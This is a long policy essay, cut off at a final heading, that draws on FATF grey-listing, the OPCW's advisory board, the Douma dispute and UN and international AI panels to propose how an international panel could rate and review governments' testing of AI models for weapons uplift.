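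A parliament can pass a good law against money laundering in a few months. If prosecutors then bring only two cases in five years, the country may be rated compliant for its laws but still get a low rating for effectiveness. A combined score would hide that weakness. A country with good ratings on 36 of the 40 recommendations but only one of the 11 effectiveness outcomes would have 37 good ratings out of 51, or 73%.

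The FATF mainly assessed laws in the early 2000s and shifted its focus to effectiveness in 2012–13. Kida and Paetzold note that some countries that had left the grey list by changing their laws may have returned to it because they did not apply those laws well. Kuwait left the list in 2015. In June 2024, the FATF expressed concern about the effectiveness of Kuwait's system, according to Financial Institutions News (2024). Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) reported that the FATF put Kuwait back on the list in February 2026.

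The current round of evaluations, which began in 2024, puts more weight on effectiveness. Its cycle is six years, compared with about ten in earlier rounds, according to AML Intelligence. FATF (2022) gives countries three years after an evaluation to fix their deficiencies. If they don't, they automatically face further measures, which can include public criticism. The first two reports appeared in December 2025, and FATF (2026) has since adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore.

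Even six years would be much too long for AI testing, because an institute's methods could be out of date within months. A panel would have to update its ratings at least once a year, which is one reason to keep them few and simple.

### Getting on and off the grey list

Under the rules that Kida and Paetzold describe, a country with a poor evaluation had a year to fix its main deficiencies before the FATF considered listing it. If it had not done enough, it agreed on an action plan with the FATF and went on the grey list. A country that refused to commit to a plan went on the blacklist, which now contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but not against countries on the grey list.

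Côte d'Ivoire joined the grey list in October 2024 with an action plan that covered bank supervision, investigations and enforcement. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the FATF judged the plan substantially complete in June 2026. The FATF requires a visit before it removes a country from the list, so assessors went to check that the reforms were working and likely to last. The FATF removed Côte d'Ivoire in October.

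### What a listing costs

A country may already be in financial trouble when it is grey-listed, so a later fall in foreign investment doesn't prove that the listing caused it. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold tried to separate the effect of listing from that of existing trouble. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which the FATF had listed.

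The analysis started with 2,842 possible control variables, such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates, including many combinations of these. Lasso, a machine-learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction, selected one set that predicted capital inflows and another that predicted a listing. An ordinary regression then estimated the effect of the listing while controlling for both sets. This makes the estimate less likely to leave out something that affects both listings and investment, although it cannot account for causes that nobody measured.

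After grey-listing, capital inflows fell by an estimated 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, inflows would be about $1.9 billion lower in each affected quarter.

The 7.6% estimate covers the period from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it. With a window of only one quarter on either side, it falls to 4.8%. Listings account for only about 0.7% of the observations, so a few unusual cases could strongly affect the result. The researchers left out the four quarters after the listing period, and in a separate analysis inflows recovered after the initial drop. The estimate therefore describes a temporary fall and would be a poor guide to the effect of several years on the list.

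More recently, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimated a smaller effect in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper. They estimated that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same country. They also looked for a sudden change at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. When countries left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

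Kida and Paetzold show that earlier studies disagree. Kudrle (2009) found little systematic effect on 38 tax havens. Balakina and colleagues (2016) found no consistent effect on total bank claims across 126 countries. Collin and colleagues (2016) counted payment messages between banks and found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, but did not consistently send fewer. I think the evidence supports a moderate cost, probably closer to the 2026 estimate than to 7.6%. None of these studies shows that grey-listing reduces money laundering, which nobody can measure well.

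### Why governments change their laws

The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that markets enforce the FATF's standards. Investors use the list as a quick guide to risk, and banks reduce their business with listed countries to limit compliance costs. This gives governments a financial reason to comply, even though nobody can order them to. In Morse's data on 39 countries, ten of which were listed, a listing reduced bank inflows by about 15% to 16%.

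Fear of these losses may matter as much as the losses themselves. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a La Trobe University study for the German development agency GIZ, found that people had used warnings of economic harm to get countries to comply. In some cases, businesses and civil society groups used the threat to press their own governments. Studies of capital flows in listed countries leave out governments that reformed in time to avoid a listing, and prompting those reforms may be the list's main benefit.

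Banks often react automatically to a FATF listing. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many keep country-risk categories in their compliance software and update them when the FATF publishes its list. A bank may then run extra checks or suspend a relationship without anyone there having read the evaluation.

### Objections to the list

One objection is that governments pass laws for show. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. The list gives this some support. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 jurisdictions in June 2026, and four of them left the list in October. Of the 18 that remain, 12 had been listed and removed before, according to Kida and Paetzold's table of past listings. Some of them probably returned because the FATF had raised its standards,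 but lasting reform would have led to fewer returns. The FATF has responded by giving more weight to effectiveness and visiting countries before it removes them.

Another objection is that the list harms the countries least able to withstand it. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. They also cite De Koker and colleagues (2023), who associate grey-listing with less development aid. Poor countries are also unlikely to get good ratings. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that assessors gave the lowest effectiveness rating to 84% of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries. With so many outcomes at the lowest rating, the ratings do little to show which of these countries are improving.

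In response, the FATF has revised its listing process, which it says targets the countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system. In October 2026 it also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). It is too early to know how much these changes will help.

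Charities can suffer when a bank decides that a small aid transfer isn't worth the cost of checking. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that, according to the FATF, a grey-listing doesn't require extra checks on every customer connected to the listed country. In June 2026 the FATF also added UN exemptions for humanitarian aid to its recommendation on terrorism sanctions (Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026)). But statements from the FATF don't change banks' incentive to refuse these transfers, because a bank may face a large fine for breaking the rules and usually faces none for turning away a charity.

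Critics also suspect the FATF of going easy on its powerful members. No G7 country appears among the listings from 2000 to 2017 or on the June 2026 list. This could be because G7 countries have better systems. The FATF has listed less powerful members, including Argentina, Greece and Turkey. A fair test would compare what happened to more and less powerful countries with the same ratings. The procedure offers some protection against favoritism, because one powerful country cannot rewrite the assessors' report if others object, but it offers less protection against private bargaining before the meeting. The FATF adopted its new evaluation of the United States in October 2026. Publication is planned for December and will let outsiders compare the American ratings with those of other members.

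### A two-part rating for national AI testing

A panel could give one rating to a state's arrangements for testing AI models and another to how well the testing works. The table outlines what each rating might cover.

| Subject | Arrangements | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | A law or agreement entitles testers to versions without safeguards | Testers received the right versions in time |
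| Elicitation | The institute has a written method and trained staff | The staff find hidden abilities in proficiency tests |
| Reporting | Staff must file a dated plan before they start | Final reports include every test in the plan |
| Conclusions | Someone outside the team checks each finding | The panel agrees that the evidence supports recent findings |
| Use of findings | Testers have a route to the responsible minister | The government responded to the last worrying result |

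The two ratings could differ widely. The EU might do well on the arrangements for access because its AI Office has legal powers, but its performance would depend on how well the office used them. Britain might do worse on the arrangements but better on performance, since companies give its institute access voluntarily. Publishing the ratings separately would show each government what to work on and stop a state from offsetting poor testing with impressive rules.

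Arrangements would be much easier to rate than performance, as they are for the FATF, because a reader can check a law from a desk. Performance ratings would depend heavily on proficiency tests, which cover only some of the skills an assessment needs. The panel should therefore be willing to leave a performance rating blank when it has too little evidence, rather than give a "moderate" that nobody could justify.

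### Who would react to a bad rating

If Morse is right that the grey list works because banks respond to it, an AI rating would need some other group with a reason to respond, since no bank will cut off a country over its AI institute's poor elicitation of model capabilities.

Other governments are the most likely to act on the ratings. States might agree to accept each other's assessments if the institute that produced them had good ratings. A company whose model had passed in a well-rated state could then avoid repeating the tests elsewhere, so it would have a reason to want good testing in its home country. A bad rating would mean more tests, longer delays and perhaps complaints from the company to its own government. This would work only if other states required tests, and few currently could.

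AI companies might also prefer to share unreleased models with institutes rated well for security, though a company with a dangerous model might be happy with a weak tester. Legislators and journalists would probably notice a bad rating, especially if a rival country had a better one. Their attention could shame a government into spending more, although shame alone did not get Japan to change its inspection rules after 2007.

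The pressure would be weakest on the United States and China, which matter most because they make most of the leading models. Other countries want access to those models whatever the panel thinks of American or Chinese testing. A state that makes no advanced models might also have little to lose from a bad rating. I therefore expect ratings would have the most effect on middle-sized countries with active institutes and a reputation to protect.

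### Would ratings make states less candid?

An institute that gets only private advice has a good reason to tell reviewers about its problems, but with a public rating, every admission could lower its grade. METR learned of errors at Anthropic because the company disclosed them, and a government facing a public grade might not have disclosed similar errors.

A panel could reward candour by penalising admitted flaws less than flaws it discovers itself, but the discount would have to be large. If reviewers find about 30% of undisclosed flaws, as in the experiments with medical journals, an institute that hides a flaw can expect 30% of the full penalty on average. Admitting the flaw improves its expected grade only if the penalty for admitted flaws is smaller than that. With such a large discount, however, a careless institute could admit to everything and keep a respectable rating. If better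 access led institutes to expect reviewers to find 70% of undisclosed flaws, a much smaller discount would be enough.

Giving institutes time to improve would also help. The FATF gives countries three years to act on an evaluation, so an admitted weakness does the most damage if the government doesn't fix it. An AI panel could give an institute six months to fix a flaw before it affected the public rating, unless the flaw made a current finding unsafe to rely on. The panel could also base the rating mainly on evidence that doesn't depend on candour, such as proficiency test grades and comparisons of dated plans with final reports. Interviews with testers could then stay confidential and unrated.

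## Existing scientific panels and how their members are chosen

A government that receives a bad rating will look first at who gave it. Three existing panels advise governments on AI or chemical weapons, and each chooses its members differently. States nominate the members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The United Nations used an open call for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The International AI Safety Report has a chair with a team of writers, and governments nominate a separate group of advisers. None of these panels judges a state's own tests, so nobody has seen how well their selection rules would withstand objections from a government defending its own finding.

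| | OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | UN scientific panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise the Director-General on science relevant to the chemical weapons treaty | Synthesise existing research on AI outside the military domain | Synthesise research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Who proposes members | Member states | Candidates answer an open call, and states may also nominate | The chair assembles the writers, and governments nominate the advisers |
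| Who appoints them | The Director-General, after consulting states | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair for writers, governments for advisers |
| Size and term | 25 members, three years, at most two terms in a row | 40 members, three years | Over 100 experts, edition by edition |
| Support | OPCW staff and voluntary gifts from states | UN staff and voluntary gifts from states and a private fund | A secretariat at the UK's AI Security Institute |
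| Sources | Research, expert briefings and OPCW staff | Existing research | Published evidence |
| Disagreement | Consensus if possible, otherwise the report records minority views | A broad consensus that no member endorses in full | The writers describe disputes in the text |

### The OPCW's board

Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), each member state may nominate experts, and the Director-General chooses 25 of them in consultation with the states. The members must cover the relevant sciences and represent the regions fairly. The OPCW's *Call for Nominations to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2024) allowed each state two candidates, asked any state that nominated two to include at least one woman, and listed AI among the skills the board needed. Experts could be nominated only with the endorsement of their state's delegation in The Hague or its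 national authority for the treaty.

Members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board serve as independent experts, but many work for governments. Of the 25 members in January 2023, at least eight worked for defence or military research bodies, including those of Britain, France, India, Pakistan and the United States, according to the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board*. This is understandable, since few other employers let a chemist work with nerve agents, but a member who criticises a government's science may be criticising her own employer. The Swedish and French members managed laboratories that the OPCW grades in proficiency tests.

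The board handles conflicts of interest privately. A member must tell the Director-General about any activity that could affect her impartiality, or appear to, and must also report colleagues' conflicts. The Director-General informs the other members and may ask her to give up the activity or stop taking part in the board's work. Members also sign secrecy agreements and declare each year who paid for them to attend certain meetings.

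The rules protect dissent better than they protect independence from employers. If the board can't reach a consensus, its report should reflect minority views. When a temporary working group finishes a study, the board can comment on the group's report but must attach it unchanged to its own. The Director-General then sends the board's reports to the member states' Executive Council with his own response, so he can disagree publicly but can't edit them. An AI panel could adopt these rules almost word for word, and METR would have had an easier time with OpenAI under similar rules.

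### What the OPCW's working group on AI did

The Director-General set up a temporary working group on AI for 2025, with 15 members from the board, universities and industry. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's final report, was ready in March 2026. It covers AI tools that plan how to make a chemical, automated laboratories, data handling, chemical identification from sensor readings, and inspector training.

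The members concluded that AI could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. At the group's meeting in June 2025, one subgroup had found that the publicly available planning tools it reviewed typically lead users to routes already in the scientific literature, and that judging whether a new route would work still takes deep human expertise (OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working* (2025)). These findings are useful expert judgement about uplift, but they do not measure it, because the group drew on presentations and existing research.

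The group heard 26 presentations: three from OPCW staff, ten from its own members and 13 from invited experts. Six of the 14 invited speakers worked for companies, including Google DeepMind, IBM and Nvidia. Google DeepMind and Chemical.AI, a chemistry software company, each supplied a speaker and a member of the group. The Google DeepMind member led the subgroup on planning and automating chemical production, which also considered misuse. Nobody from the British or American testing institutes appears among the members or the invited speakers.

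The European Union and the United States paid for the group's work, and China hosted the June meeting in Shanghai, so the group has politically broader backing than most AI bodies. The board also has a trust fund for voluntary gifts, and Mexico and the Philippines had recently contributed to it when the board met in April 2025 (OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025)).

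About half of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI. They include a system for processing states' declarations, a secure chatbot for staff, and simulations for training inspectors. The group also recommended that the OPCW keep monitoring AI, hire AI specialists, draw up signs of misuse that national authorities could look for, and pair countries that have advanced AI skills with countries developing them. The group did not review any state's testing of AI models or recommend that the OPCW do so. Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, told the Executive Council that Germany welcomed the report and a new AI adviser post at the OPCW.

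The report's glossary wrongly defines a large language model as a program that uses "knowledge bases and inference rules", which describes an expert system, a much older kind of AI. An editor most likely attached the wrong definition to the term, but the error is relevant to the choice of reviewers because a group of specialists in AI and chemistry did not catch it. The group also used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine members' contributions into draft text, which human experts then reviewed. A review panel that handled secret test records could not do this with a commercial service, and it would look foolish if it used a model whose assessment it was reviewing.

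In its 2026 presentation of findings, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the OPCW group called its analysis scientific and left political considerations to the Director-General and the member states. An AI review panel would find it harder to separate the two, because a minister will hear a purely technical finding, such as "This trial was too small to support the minister's conclusion," as a political one.

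### The UN's open call

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint to a scientific panel on AI. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be UN employees. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country.

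More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI, and about one in 65 was chosen. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, two UN agencies and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. The resulting list includes experts from countries with deep political differences. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists experts from Iran, Israel and Russia, as well as two each from Germany and the United States. An open call lets people apply without a government's approval, but it does not make the final choice more transparent. One US objection to the panel, the Inquirer reported, was the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

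The members serve in a personal capacity, but questions remain about who might influence them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the 40 have their main jobs at large American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing employees' unfavourable research. The limit on nationality did little to prevent this. Only two of the 40 members are American, so at least two of the four must have counted towards other countries. A rule meant to spread seats across the world can therefore still leave them concentrated in one country's industry. For a weapons panel, the type of employer and the country it is based in matter at least as much as the member's nationality.

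Governments also disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, recalls that his bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any such role. Governments could not agree, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of member states decides such rules.

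The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. It covers seven subjects, from the economy to child safety, one of which combines security with environmental effects. The next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027. Between reports, the panel can issue shorter thematic briefs, which go through less scientific review. A weapons panel would also have to choose between publishing quickly and reviewing its findings more thoroughly.

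### Has the UN panel shown that it is independent?

A week after the panel's preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers still had to take the panel's independence on trust. The report lists its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amount or conditions of each contribution. The General Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term, but the report includes none of these disclosures.

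The critics also object to how the panel presents disagreement. Forty experts from different fields must have had serious disputes, yet the report presents a broad consensus and adds that no member endorses every point. Readers cannot tell whether one member doubted a claim or 19 did. The panel also warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on developers' evidence.

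Tucker and colleagues say that none of this proves anyone has captured the panel. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it, so they are not opposed to the idea itself. Their complaints about money and declarations seem right, and the UN could quickly fix both by publishing a list. Their suspicion that the focus on advanced AI reflects the interests of prominent members is weaker, because those members may have become prominent by working on the most important risks. The critics want the panel to explain how it chose its topics, which would let readers decide whether the suspicion is justified.

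Existing scientific panels handle conflicts of interest in at least three ways. The European Medicines Agency puts individual experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel has a standing committee that reviews confidential declarations. An AI review panel should probably publish each reviewer's employer, funders and recent clients, and withhold only details that could put someone in danger. Governments are likely to look for such links anyway, so it is better to declare them in advance.

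Disclosure will not resolve concerns about the panel's own secretariat. Oweke reports that governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money. Tucker and colleagues found that the office now houses the secretariat. They recommend pooled funding and a clear separation between the scientists and the office that serves them.

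### The International AI Safety Report

Governments agreed to support a shared scientific report on AI at a summit in Britain in November 2023, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and leads its writing team. More than 30 governments, along with international organisations, nominated the members of a separate advisory panel. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in the report.

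This arrangement gives governments a chance to correct mistakes and see criticism in advance without giving them a veto. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A review panel could also avoid a government veto by letting state-nominated advisers comment on its methods while only the reviewers sign the opinions. It would have to keep those advisers away from individual cases, or a state could learn a rival's test results through its adviser.

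The International AI Safety Report relies on published evidence, which limits what it can establish about weapons. The 2026 edition notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The writers could report these decisions, but they had no right to inspect the developers' files to check whether the tests were sound. If a developer had tested poorly and found no risk, there would have been no such decision to report.

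The 2026 edition also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. This gap is a good reason for a review panel to examine how governments draw conclusions from test results. It also means that a reviewer could find a test well designed and well run and still not know how much the model would help a real attacker.

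The two AI panels overlap in their leadership. When the UN panel released its report, Bengio issued a message about it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio is an obvious choice for either role, but if the same few people lead every panel, agreement between panels is weaker evidence than it looks, as is agreement between states that share a question set.

### When nearly every expert has a conflict

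Most people with practical experience of testing for uplift work for AI developers or a handful of governments. Many of the rest are at small non-profits, such as SecureBio and METR, that need developers' cooperation to access unreleased models. A strict conflict-of-interest rule could leave a panel with nobody who has tested for uplift.

Suppose there are 12 such people. Six work for developers, two for the British government, one for the American, one for the Chinese, and two for non-profits. A panel has to review a British assessment of an American company's model. The six developer employees cannot serve, since each works for the company that made the model or for a competitor. Neither can the two British officials. That leaves four. If the panel needs to read British secrets, the Chinese official will not get clearance, which leaves three. If one of the non-profits tested the same model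 for the company last year, its employee is also excluded, which leaves two.

The numbers are invented, but the real pool probably shrinks similarly. The panel could exclude people from particular cases instead of from the whole panel. The OPCW's rule, which makes a conflicted member give up either the conflicting activity or the board seat, is too broad for this. A Google DeepMind scientist could help write the panel's guide to elicitation, which every state would see, but take no part in reviewing assessments of models from Google or its rivals. Someone who leaves a developer could wait a year or two before reviewing such cases.

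A panel of eight might need only two or three people who have run uplift tests themselves. Much of the work calls for virologists, chemists and statisticians, who are far easier to find outside the AI industry and the richest countries. By November 2024, the OPCW had approved laboratories in 25 states for environmental samples alone.

### Four ways to choose the reviewers

Existing panels combine selection methods. States nominate candidates for the OPCW's board and an official then appoints the members, while the UN started with an open call. The least familiar option is a lottery, in which an organiser would first build a roster of people who had passed a competence test, much like the climate reviewers' roster, and then draw each team from it at random.

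| Rule | Expertise | Geographic balance | Security clearance | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State nomination | Strong from a few states, uneven elsewhere | Good if regions have reserved seats | Easiest, since many nominees already have it | Weak against governments |
| Appointment by an official | As good as the official's judgement | Good if the official wants it | The official can check in advance | Depends on who can pressure the official |
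| Open call | Widest choice | Poor without quotas | Slow, since most applicants have none | Better against governments, open to industry |
| Lottery from a qualified roster | As good as the roster, with some bad draws | Good only with separate draws | States must clear people before the draw | Hard to manipulate after the roster is complete |

Nomination by states is the selection method best suited to secret work, because a government can nominate someone it has already cleared. It is also the worst for independent judgement, since the government can decline to renominate someone who embarrassed it. States have accepted a board chosen this way at the OPCW, but its members mostly advise on technology and seldom have to tell a particular government that its work was poor.

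An official can assemble a panel with the right mix of skills, which a lottery may not do. The official can also consider whether candidates work well together and finish their reports. But the selection then depends on one person, who may want to be reappointed by the same governments whose tests the panel reviews. Limiting the official to a single fixed term and publishing the reasons for each choice would reduce the pressure to please those governments.

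The UN's open call drew 2,600 candidates, by far the largest field, but a larger field does not necessarily include more people who can test for uplift. Most of the candidates could presumably discuss AI's effects on society or the economy, which was expertise the UN panel needed. For a weapons panel, an open call would be most useful for finding qualified people no government would think to nominate, such as a university statistician or a retired inspector.

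A simple lottery would be risky because the skills are unevenly spread. Suppose a roster has 60 people, 12 of whom have run uplift tests, the kind of work under review, and the organiser draws eight. The chance of drawing none of the 12 is (48/60) × (47/59) × … × (41/53), or about 15%, and the chance of drawing at most one is about 49%. The organiser can avoid this with separate draws, for example three from the testers, three from the weapons scientists and two from the statisticians, with a limit on how many may come from one region.

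A lottery also protects only the last step of selection. If a government got three compliant experts onto that roster of 60, a team of eight drawn from the whole list would have about a 35% chance of including at least one of them. Excluding reviewers from cases involving their own country would stop them from protecting that government directly, but they could still go easy on its allies or be harsh on its rivals. The competence test and the conflict checks therefore matter more than the draw.

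The best arrangement is probably a mixture of methods. Anyone could apply to the roster, and states could nominate people, but every candidate would have to find the errors planted in a test assessment. For each review, an official would remove anyone with a conflict of interest, then draw eight reviewers by specialty. The draw would take place after the state had submitted its assessment, so that the state could not tailor it to known reviewers. The state could object to a reviewer by giving reasons, and perhaps reject one without giving any. A government that can refuse one reviewer is more likely to accept the other seven. If it objected to all eight, the panel could publish that fact.

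Security clearance would remain the hardest requirement to reconcile with the others, because each state would mostly clear reviewers from friendly states. The panel could let the whole team choose the questions, then have the cleared members consult the secret files and report back on each one. A reviewer from a rival state would then know that someone had asked about the sample size, the model version and the missing tests, even if she had to trust a colleague about what the files contained.

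## Political attacks on expert panels and their findings

A government that dislikes a panel's findings, or expects to, can attack even a carefully chosen panel. It can deny the panel's authority to examine the subject, try to remove its leader, dispute its evidence, or withdraw funding and cooperation. States have done each of these things to existing international bodies, with very different results.

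### The mandate of the UN's AI panel

The United States objected to the UN's scientific panel on AI before the panel had written anything. When the General Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the 40 members, the American delegation asked for a recorded vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) gives the result as 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP (2026).

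The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. This misdescribes the panel, which only summarises existing research and cannot regulate anything. The United States may have been more worried that the panel's reports would influence governments that do regulate.

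The panel continued its work after the vote. It published its first report in July, and Brookings notes that the United States took part in the meeting where the panel presented it, although only at working level. In September the panel presented another report, on the risk of losing control of AI agents (Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*). The panel did not need American consent for any of this. A panel that reviews national assessments, however, would need the American government to hand over its test records voluntarily, because 117 votes could not compel it to.

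The UN panel also tries to stay out of politics by making no policy recommendations, according to Mila, the Canadian AI institute founded by the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio. This would give less protection to a panel that reviews national risk assessments, because even its technical findings would be about particular governments.

The United States also withheld its support from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists countries that nominated advisers, including Britain, China and India but not the United States. The list may be incomplete, but Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether the American government disliked the content or was retreating from international projects. The writers had full discretion over the text,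 so they could publish without American backing. American companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI still reviewed it.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the OPCW. Member states appointed him in 1997 and in 2000 reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign. It accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has long said that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have opened the country to his inspectors and weakened the case for war.

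*Judgment No. 2232* of the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at international organisations, records the votes that followed. In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. The motion received 17 votes in favour and 5 against, with 18 abstentions, and failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of all Council members. The United States then called a special session of all the treaty's members, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

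The special session also required a two-thirds majority, but it did not count abstentions. The United States won there on its second attempt with 48 votes, which were 87% of the votes for and against but only 49% of the states that took part. The dismissal would have failed under the Council's rule, and the March motion would have passed with 77% under the special session's rule.

Bustani also alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The tribunal did not need to decide whether this was true. It noted that the United States was a major funder and that member states had "felt bound" to dismiss him at its insistent request. In July 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside because the members had given extremely vague reasons and no independent body had heard his defence. It accepted that grave misconduct might justify removing the head of an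 organisation, but held that a power to remove them at will would expose international officials to political pressure.

The OPCW had to pay Bustani his salary up to May 2005, 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 euros in costs. He had not asked for his job back. By the time of the ruling, he had been gone for 15 months, his successor was in place, and the United States had invaded Iraq, so it came too late to protect the independence of the office before the war.

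An AI panel would need protections in place before a political attack. Its rules could list the grounds for dismissing a chair, require an independent hearing before any dismissal vote, and set the threshold at two-thirds of all members rather than two-thirds of those voting. The hearing would also help governments with a genuine complaint. Some of the American charges against Bustani may have been fair, but nobody established which ones were because there was no hearing.

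### The dispute over Douma

In April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, in what appeared to be a chlorine attack. The United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syria within a week, long before the OPCW could report. Readers would therefore also treat the OPCW's findings as a verdict on those strikes. In March 2019, the OPCW's fact-finding team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The team had no mandate to say who was responsible.

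Two OPCW inspectors disputed the work. Ian Henderson had studied two gas cylinders found at the scene and thought they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. If so, rebels had probably staged the attack. Brendan Whelan, the main author of an early draft, complained that the final report omitted the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. Whelan (2026) says he was challenging bias in the investigation, not necessarily disputing that a chemical attack had happened.

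The OPCW replied that Henderson's work concerned who was responsible for the attack, and told him to pass it to a separate team set up to identify perpetrators. It also said that Whelan and his colleagues had agreed in writing to the 2018 interim report. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), which strongly criticizes both men, adds that the final report dealt with most of the material missing from the interim one, and that Whelan's draft had not ruled out a chemical attack.

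After someone leaked Henderson's study in May 2019, the OPCW investigated the leak. Daily Herald (2020) described the inquiry as independent and external, but Melono (2020), the OPCW's deputy head, told member states that she had led it herself with help from two outside investigators. The inquiry found that both inspectors had deliberately breached confidentiality. Director-General Fernando Arias said they "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

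Russia, Syria's main ally, took up the inspectors' case. United Nations (2020) records an informal meeting at which Security Council members heard a statement from Henderson. He said the team had serious misgivings by July 2018 about whether a chemical attack had occurred. He also said he held the OPCW in the highest regard and wanted science and engineering to settle the matter. At the same meeting, the head of a Russian foundation presented testimony from 15 witnesses.

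The OPCW team responsible for identifying perpetrators spent two years on the Douma attack and in 2023 blamed the Syrian air force. It tested several theories that Russia supported, including that rebels had planted the cylinders and bodies, but could not substantiate them. Russia and Syria refused to cooperate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Outside experts had already read the leaked documents and concluded that these did not undermine the 2019 report (Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*).

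Whelan later won a case of his own at the tribunal that had ruled for Bustani. The judges found that the OPCW had not followed due process when it censured him, and awarded him 20,000 euros of the 350,000 he had sought. As Al-Bab points out, they did not consider who was right about Douma. Correspondence that emerged in the case showed that Whelan had tried for months to raise his concerns with Arias, and that an official had told staff Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". ScheerPost (2026), which sides with the inspectors, reports that the OPCW also admitted concealing the toxicologists' opinion and the fact that it had consulted them.

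The main finding about Douma has held up well, because a second team tested the rival explanation and rejected it. The OPCW still made a serious mistake if it left out a contrary expert opinion. It could have published the toxicologists' view without naming them and explained why other evidence outweighed it. This would have left much less for Whelan to reveal and for Russia to use against the OPCW.

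### A leaked control sample

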